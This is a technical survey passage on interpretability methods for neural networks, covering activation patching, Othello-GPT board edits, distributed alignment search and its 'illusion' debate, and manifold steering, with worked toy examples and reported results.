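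Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. In the addition example, the total is still correct after the change, but the first activation now contributes 5 instead of 2. This doesn't affect the claim that the network calculates 7, but it would give a wrong answer about how much each activation normally contributes. To test whether the later layers ignore a direction, a researcher has to push the activations along it, possibly further than any input does.

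Cancellation can also make a patch misleading. Another of Grant and colleagues' examples is a layer that computes

y = h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2

in a network where h1 and h2 are always equal. On natural inputs they cancel, and the sign of y depends only on h3 and h4. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching h2 alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The output has switched to the source run's answer, as if h2 carried the information behind the decision. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

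### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Their main example of harmful divergence involves a hidden pathway. Four activations feed three ReLU units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B states to turn them into A.

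| State | (h1, h2, h3, h4) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

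Both patched states now produce the answer A. But in case 1 the answer comes entirely from u3, which is zero for every natural state, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the patch had switched on the network's usual way of recognising A.

Grant and colleagues then move the patched states back to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The flip disappears, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it, but the table gives reason to doubt this inference. For both patched states, the nearest mixture is the average of A, and the network answers B for that average. Projection therefore also removes the flip in case 2, which came through u1, a unit that natural A states use too. In this network, projecting back can't distinguish a flip through a hidden pathway from one through a normal route. Grant and colleagues also recommend checking which units switch on, which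 can tell the two apart.

### A change that stays silent until the context shifts

A patch can also have a side effect that the experiment happens not to trigger. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value k, and give it three possible answers with these scores:

- A: u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3
- B: 0.25
- C: u3 + k − 1

The network answers with the highest-scoring letter, and ties go to the earlier letter. In the patched case 1, u3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. With k = 0 the answer is A, as intended, but once k exceeds 0.75, C wins. In natural states u3 is zero, so C scores only k − 1 and can't win until k exceeds 1.25. When k is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore answers C, which no natural state would lead to.

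Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. A researcher who had run the experiment only with k = 0 would have missed it. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space, though they acknowledge that nobody can test every context. They also propose training interventions to stay close to natural states, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

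These networks are hand-built, so they show that harmful divergence is possible, but not how often it happens. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that hidden pathways may be uncommon when an intervention only weakens a few neurons. DAS may be more likely to trigger them, because it searches for directions that change the output and can find ones that natural inputs barely activate.

### Othello boards that no game reaches

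Some experiments require an unnatural activation state. The best-known example involves Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top-rated move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

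Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the contents of each tile from the model's activations. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of tiles. To test whether the model uses this information, they adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe classified a chosen tile differently. If the model works out its moves from the board, it should then predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

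An edit to a single layer tended not to last. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc. Attention still had access to the activations at earlier moves, which described the real game. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards. Editing five layers worked best. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), a later discussion of the experiment, adds that editing one layer also has the expected effect, but less reliably.

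They tested 1,000 edits to positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 to positions that it can't. The rules still determine which moves are legal in an unreachable position. If there are N legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from those predictions.

| Edited board | Average error without the edit | Average error with the edit |
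|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong move counts twice, once for the illegal move and once for the legal one it displaced. An average error of 0.06 therefore means about three wrong moves per 100 boards.

The impossible boards make this a stricter test. The model can't have learned from its training games which moves go with these boards, so it can't rely on a memorised list of boards and moves. Ordinary inputs also can't isolate the effect of a single tile, because a different list of moves would normally change other tiles too, or at least the order in which the discs appeared.

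A hidden pathway is also a much less plausible explanation here than in the ReLU example. That network had only two possible answers, and any route that made the sum positive gave the expected one. The Othello model predicts an exact set of moves that differs from board to board. A pathway with no role in normal play would have to apply the rules of Othello correctly about as often as the model itself does.

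### How the Othello result has held up

Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong. The first worry was that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from information about the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Later researchers found that a linear probe works if it labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Edits along these linear directions changed the predicted moves in the same way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that all learned similar board features, which strengthens the evidence that the activations contain information about the board.

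In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that how much the board representation influences a model's moves depends on the layer and the model's complexity. In late layers and in shallow models, a probe can read the board accurately even when editing the board representation has little effect on the moves.

The comparison between reachable and unreachable boards also needed checking. In the original test, "natural" describes the board, so the edited activations may still differ from those that a real game with that board would produce. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) report in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that the original implementation doesn't ensure that a legal game can reach the board after a disc changes colour. They trained a similar model and used an exhaustive search over games to sort 996 edited boards into 441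 reachable and 555 unreachable.

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the model on simpler versions of the game. In two of them, discs never change colour once placed. In two, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The table shows results for two of their three editing methods. *Gradient* is close to Li and colleagues' method. *Map* overwrites the activations at one layer with a vector that a small network predicts from the desired board. A score of −1 means the predicted moves match the original board, and +1 means they match the edited one. The first column shows how well a linear probe reads the board, where 1 is perfect.

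| Game | Probe | Gradient, reachable | Gradient, unreachable | Map, reachable | Map, unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.79 |
| Adjacent placement | 0.947 | +0.09 | −0.12 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| Adjacent placement, fixed colours | 0.988 | – | −0.96 | – | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, fixed colours | 1.000 | – | −0.97 | – | −0.93 |

In the standard game, edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. The third method, which writes once along the linear probe's directions, scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones. The success of single edits also removes the concern that Li and colleagues had overwritten so many layers that little of the model's own computation was left. Single edits worked best in the middle of the network and failed in the later layers, which suggests that the model first computes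 the board state and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

In the simpler games, edits often failed although the board was easy to read. The table has empty cells because, without colour changes, the number of moves fixes how many discs of each colour there are, so no game can lead to a board on which just one disc has switched colour. Brodjian and colleagues found evidence that the impossibility of these boards did not cause the failures. With adjacent placement and fixed colours, a map fitted only to positions after the same number of moves scored +0.86 on them.

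They suggest that the outcome depends on what the model has to keep track of to predict the next move. In the last game in the table, every playthrough fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's position determines its colour. The model never needs to store colour separately, and its training data contain nothing about what should happen if a disc had the other colour. Similarly, the two hidden activations of the toy networks are equal on every input, so either one determines the other. A failed edit in such a game doesn't show that the model plays it badly.

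For the standard game, the edits support the claim that the middle layers contain information about individual tiles, and that later layers use it to work out legal moves by a procedure that also works on boards that do not occur in real games. The edits are not evidence about how the model derives the board from the list of moves, because they overwrite the result of that step.

Even a successful edit may not work the way the researcher thinks it does. Brodjian and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the next frame of a simple video of two moving discs. When they edited a disc's position along the directions their probes had found, the prediction didn't change as it should have. Edits using the map from positions to activations did work, but apparently because the map wrote a partly drawn version of the next frame into the network. The researchers could therefore set the discs'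 positions even though the model may never have represented them as such.

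## Learned directions that move the output more than the whole state does

In the Othello experiments, researchers trained probes to read the board state from the activations, then used the probes to edit the board state there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) skips the reading step and searches directly for directions in activation space that change the output in the expected way when patched. A successful search may have found directions the network uses, or it may only have found a way to produce the output it was optimized for.

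### How DAS works

Patching one activation at a time can miss a variable that the network spreads over several. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, shows this with a network that computes AND. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and its hidden activations are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. Suppose it stores x1 and x2 separately before combining them. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying the stored x1 from the source should then change the output to true. Patching h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still false. But h1 and h2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with the source's and rotate again, the activations are (0.60, 1.28).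 This gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is true.

DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm that the network might implement, one of its intermediate variables, a layer, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the later layers compute as usual.
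4. Work out what the algorithm would output if the variable had its source value. The training loss is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the patched network gives that output a high probability.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent over many pairs of inputs, leaving the network's weights alone.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of base-source pairs for which the patched network gives the algorithm's output. With k = 1, DAS learns a single direction d of length 1. The patch adds (d·Δ)d to the base activations, where Δ is the source activations minus the base activations.

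In one test, a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In a language model, DAS also scored 100% for a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split these directions almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. So the model had stored the two words together, and the perfect score didn't show that it had already worked out how they were related. The same test failed to split the first network's directions for matching pairs.

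The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks. It did no better than chance in small ones, which they took as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so this evidence doesn't extend to networks that wide.

### A direction with two unrelated halves

A patch along d can only work if the two inputs differ along d and the later layers respond to d. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that d can meet both conditions by combining a *disconnected* component, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a *dormant* component, which doesn't vary with the input but would affect the output if it changed.

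Their example is a network with hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output 2·h2 + h3, which always equals x. h1 is disconnected from the output, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the input to the output. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would give the same output, but this patch leaves h3 unchanged. It works through a hidden pathway, using the difference in h1 to activate h2.

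Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP's activations that encodes which of the two names came first. A matrix maps these 3,072 activations to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP in the task. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The patches were meant to give the wrong name the higher logit. The table shows how far the logit difference between the names fell, as a percentage of its original value, and how often the answer flipped.

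| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one learned direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so DAS had not simply memorised the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

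### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their best argument is that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because a good direction can fail it. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) picks out h3, the activation that everyone agrees is responsible for the output. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

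The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so the good direction does worse on the test. Wu and colleagues used the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, restores the output to 5 for both directions, because both leave a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to make the loss larger. Neither version of the test correctly distinguishes the two directions in this network.

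Wu and colleagues also explain why a useful direction will often lie partly in dimensions that the next step ignores. As the input varies, the activations move along some surface, and there is no reason for that surface to avoid those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the good and illusory directions. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate components.

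In the rest of their reply, which concerns the experiments, Wu and colleagues argue that a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and that nobody using the usual accuracy score would have claimed it had succeeded. In a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to learn to return the source's answer.

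These objections weaken the toy example and the experiment on facts more than the comparison between −8% and 46.7%, which doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts. Makelov and colleagues also have a fair answer on accuracy, which is that circuits often have several components contributing to the same signal. Three components that each moved the logit difference by almost half would together flip the answer.

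### Why a part can exceed the whole

Patching the residual-stream direction in the table also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, yet Makelov and colleagues considered that direction faithful to the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how both cases can arise. They compare each learned patch with whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on there.

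As before, z is the logit of the source answer minus that of the base answer. Let w be the gradient of z, which gives the rate at which z changes with each activation. If w stays constant over the patch, adding a vector v to the activations changes z by w·v. This is what "to first order" means here. Patching along d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

Now take a full set of directions d₁, …, dₙ at right angles to each other. The parts of Δ along them add up to Δ, so

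e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = w·[(d₁·Δ)d₁ + … + (dₙ·Δ)dₙ] = w·Δ,

which is the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts, taken together, push the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's example has two activations, and the input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0). The table shows the calculation for two gradients.

| Gradient w | Direction patched | Change in activations | Effect |
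|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

With w = (1, 1), the variable's direction is (1, 0), and patching it changes the output by exactly 1. Patching a direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, because it also moves the second activation by 0.354, which changing the input never does. This direction has the larger effect even though it isolates the variable less well.

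With w = (0, 1), the output ignores the first activation and the input never changes the second. Patching the whole state therefore has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, and on this account it is the extreme case of a much more common effect.

For a single pair, the largest possible effect of one direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). This exceeds the whole-state effect unless w and Δ point the same way. If θ is the angle between them, the largest one-direction effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. On tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°. At that angle the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3, so a search could find a direction with a much larger effect than the whole state.

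### Changing only the training target

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included subject-verb agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and the indirect-object task. They first trained DAS directions on the last residual-stream vector before the output. That vector is a complete cut, so patching all of it gives exactly the total effect T.

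With the usual cross-entropy loss, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When training started from the same random directions but used a squared error that penalised any departure from T, the effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The network and the inputs were the same, so the loss must account for the difference. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the patched network is certain of the source answer, and the source run is usually less certain than that.

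Testing on held-out pairs doesn't solve the problem. On new templates for the indirect-object task with two names, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. The network responds to the exaggerated direction in much the same way for every name, so the exaggeration generalises. The exaggeration often disappeared, though, when the test sentences had a different construction.

Accuracy isn't a safe alternative to the logit difference either. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, DAS and whole-state patching had different effects but the same accuracy, because both got every test pair right.

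Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS patches with whole-state patches at 18,221 places (each one region of the sentence at one layer) in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. Much of the excess ran through attention, because a learned patch can make later heads attend to a word that would otherwise get little attention. Holding all later attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. When DAS was trained with a squared-error loss to match the whole-state effect at each place, its effects were close to that target, but when the target was T, they were again too large at most places.

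On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median ratio of DAS's score to whole-state patching's score is between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. The CausalGym paper concludes that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". DAS does produce the largest measured effects, but ranking methods by effect size favours those trained to produce large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which matters on 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, and the other methods beat it in 76 of 600 comparisons.

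### A check to report with every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect e of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Since a place may matter only in combination, also measure what it adds when patched together with one other region of the layer, and use the larger value, G*.
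2. Report the ratio e/G*. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

In each case they also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients. The table shows the check's results, in multiples of T, for a small Qwen model that is given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and then outputs a judgment of the movie.

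| Place | Learned effect e | G* | e/G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Last vector before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – |

"Sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10 when measured by whole-state patching, but less when measured by e. At "cherished", holding the attention fixed removes 89% of the learned effect.

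The check detects a misleading direction only if that direction moves the output more than the whole state does. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass.

### Where the first-order argument fails

Treating w as constant works well just before the output, where the first-order estimate of the whole-state effect was typically within 4% of T. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits with a curved function. The largest effects exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of its 71 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit on the logits, they exceeded it in none.

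The argument is much less reliable further inside the network. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction exceeded the theoretical maximum, mostly through attention, which can change abruptly. Additivity also fails if the gradient changes during a patch, as it does in networks A and C.

The comparison between e and G* still holds, because both are measurements. But G* can also miss a place that the network uses. In network A, patching h2 alone into the x = 0 run has no effect, although A needs h2 to answer correctly. Patching one other region along with h2 reveals its role in A, but would not be enough for a gate with three inputs. A G* near zero is therefore good evidence that a place has no effect alone or with one other region, but weaker evidence that the network never uses it.

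### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS restricts itself to rotations. If a network encodes a variable along a curve, a rotation may miss it, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this goes wrong if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

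- There are at most countably many inputs, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activation states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, since no layer loses information about the input, the map can act as a giant lookup table, identifying the inputs from the activations and selecting a state that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The second assumption holds almost surely for untrained transformers with exact real numbers, though not necessarily with rounding. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory.

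They also ran experiments on Pythia language models, using a small invertible neural network in place of the rotation. For the indirect-object task, the hypothesised algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. The flexible map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A rotation did well only as the largest model learned the task. On the matching-pairs task, the variables had seemed easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third when rotations were used, but that difference vanished with flexible maps.

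One objection is that a lookup table isn't an explanation and should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues partly agree. Their maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test names were all new. The problem is an old one in philosophy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe early accounts on which a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping connects their states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction should determine which mappings to allow.

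That seems right for lookup tables, but it isn't enough for the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, which survived many held-out tests. Requiring the maps to be linear isn't enough either. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. In one of its tests, a linear map more flexible than a rotation let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

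### Evidence about the network and evidence about the search

When a learned patch works on new inputs, the later layers respond to the learned direction in the intended way. That may be all someone needs to know to steer the model. It is evidence about how the network normally produces its answer only if the network also carries the information along that direction on ordinary inputs.

There is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the learned residual-stream direction. Patching the whole state there also flips most answers, and the direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also found that the S-Inhibition heads write to the direction, and that it points roughly the same way (with a cosine of 0.78) as the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. None of these checks relies on the objective that trained the direction. The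 direction's larger effect (140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state) is not further evidence, since a search that rewards large effects would be expected to produce it.

For the MLP direction, success is better evidence about the search than about the network. The layer's output matrix contains a direction that could shift the answer, but patching the whole layer doesn't shift it that way. Many results will fall between these two cases. At "cherished" in layer 10, about 0.10 T is evidence that the network passes on sentiment from that word. The other 0.76 T shows what a patch trained for a large effect can make the later layers do.

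## Interventions kept close to states the network reaches

A search for interventions with large effects can find directions that natural inputs barely use. Researchers have therefore tried to keep interventions close to natural states, where hidden pathways should stay inactive. They have penalized departures from those states, used a curve fitted to natural activations to guide the intervention, or changed activations only through the input. Each approach lowers the risk of a misleading effect but can make it harder to change one thing at a time.

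### A penalty for unnatural states

DAS trains a patch only on the output. Grant and colleagues add the *counterfactual latent loss*, which compares the patched state with natural ones. Suppose that the hypothesised algorithm has two variables, and that a patch should leave them with the values u and w. The researcher collects natural states from inputs that give the variables these values, and averages them. If ĥ is the patched state and h* the average, the loss is

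L = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½(ĥ·h*)/(|ĥ||h*|)

The first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second lowers L as their directions align. L reaches its minimum of −½ when the vectors are equal. The full training loss is εL plus the usual DAS loss, where ε sets the weight of the penalty.

Grant and colleagues first tried this on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. The dataset contained few natural states with exactly the right values, so for each patch they generated a text that would produce such a state. For small ε, the patched states moved closer to natural ones without a loss of accuracy.

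Grant and colleagues took more detailed measurements on artificial data. Each simulated activation vector had 16 coordinates of pure noise and two meaningful ones. The first meaningful coordinate was near −1 or 1, and the second was near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A small network learned to tell the ten combinations apart. This time, they applied the loss only to the directions assigned to the variables and trained without the output objective. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states along the meaningful coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.9988 and 0.997 respectively.

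They also trained directions on classes that lay close together and tested them on classes further apart, and vice versa. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for every 0.1 increase in the distance during training, which explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs also differed in their training objective, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence caused the poor transfer.

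The target h* can also cause problems, because an average of natural states need not be natural. In the ReLU example of a hidden pathway, the network outputs B for the average of the class A states, so pulling strongly towards that average would spoil the patch. The Llama experiment avoided this by using a single natural state as each target.

### Steering around the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steer along a curve instead of a straight line. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Their main example uses 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?", with seven starting days and steps of one to seven days.

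They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token in layer 28 and kept the 64 directions in which it varied most. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one for each day of the week, lie in order around a rough loop, and a smooth closed curve through them approximates the natural states.

A straight line between two days leaves this loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint would be 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days and 0.22 for days three steps apart.

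Wurgaft and colleagues moved from each day's average activation to every other day's in 50 steps, along either a curve or a straight line. At each step, they overwrote the activation on 16 questions and recorded the answer probabilities. Probability passed smoothly through the days in between along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

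To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when p and q are identical. For four tasks, the table shows the distance from this second curve accumulated along the steering path. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
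|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation vector, while curve steering replaced only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest from the base run. Some of curve steering's advantage may come from keeping the rest unchanged. Curve steering also combines a point on the curve with activations from another run, so the full state may not be one the network would naturally reach.

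Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. For three of the four tasks, however, they added a small penalty to discourage shortcuts through activation vectors of unusual length. The need for this penalty suggests that unnatural activations can produce natural outputs, so natural outputs alone are weak evidence that an intervention stayed near natural states.

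Fitting the curve requires labelled answers and a known order, such as the order of the weekdays. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead learn the geometry by training an encoder that places activations far apart if they lead to different output probabilities. They then steer along the shortest path, as measured by the encoder's distances. This produced more natural outputs than the earlier methods on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. This comparison has the opposite imbalance, since the new method replaces the whole activation and the others replace only 64 directions. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists.

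The weekday experiment supports the claim that the last few layers read the answer from the position on the loop. It doesn't show how the model added the days, because the intervention comes after most of the addition is done. Wurgaft and colleagues list intermediate steps of a calculation as future work, along with less clear-cut concepts such as refusal and sycophancy.

### Switching neurons off through the input

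Bleher's ablations, called *coherent counterfactual ablations*, change neurons only by moving the input, so they answer backtracking questions and pass only through reachable states.

Many changes to the input could switch off the same neurons. Bleher lowers the active ones at equal rates and moves the input as little as possible. Let u be the desired change in these neurons and J the matrix of rates at which they respond to the input coordinates. The step v is then the shortest vector with

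Jv = u,

or, if no vector satisfies this, the shortest one that comes as close as possible.

One of the hand-built networks that sort points into quadrants shows how this differs from ordinary ablation. When both coordinates of the input (x, y) are positive, two first-layer neurons have the values a = x and b = y, and the neuron for that quadrant has the value q = a + b. For the input (2, 1), q = 3.

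Switching off a with Bleher's method moves the input to (0, 1), which leaves b at 1 and lowers q to 1. Setting a to zero by hand gives the same result, because x and y can vary independently. The two methods give different results for q. Setting q to zero by hand leaves a at 2 and b at 1, so the neuron for the quadrant below, which computes a − 1.25b here, stays at 0.75. Bleher's method moves the input diagonally to (1, 0) and then across the boundary to about (0.61, −0.49), which lowers a to 0.61 and b to 0 and raises the neuron for the quadrant below from 0.75 to 1.10.

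Some neurons can't be switched off together by editing the input. In a second hand-built network, the activations of two neurons always add up to 2 on some of the inputs. Lowering one raises the other, so the method leaves those inputs unchanged. A researcher who overwrites activations can set both to zero.

Bleher collected the effects into a structure that records which neurons respond when others are switched off, alone or in groups. To check it, Bleher compared the links between pairs of neurons with the results of four standard circuit-discovery methods, which measure or estimate how the output changes when one connection is given the value it has on a different input. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the standard method kept every link that both approaches could express. A random selection of the same number of connections would do this with probability at most 0.12. But the standard methods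 can report only direct connections from one layer to the next, which make up between a third and a half of Bleher's links, so the other links remain unchecked.

The standard methods also kept 103 connections that were missing from Bleher's structures. Sixty-eight of these started at neurons that were inactive on all the inputs studied. Switching off an inactive neuron has no effect, but a patch from another quadrant can activate it.

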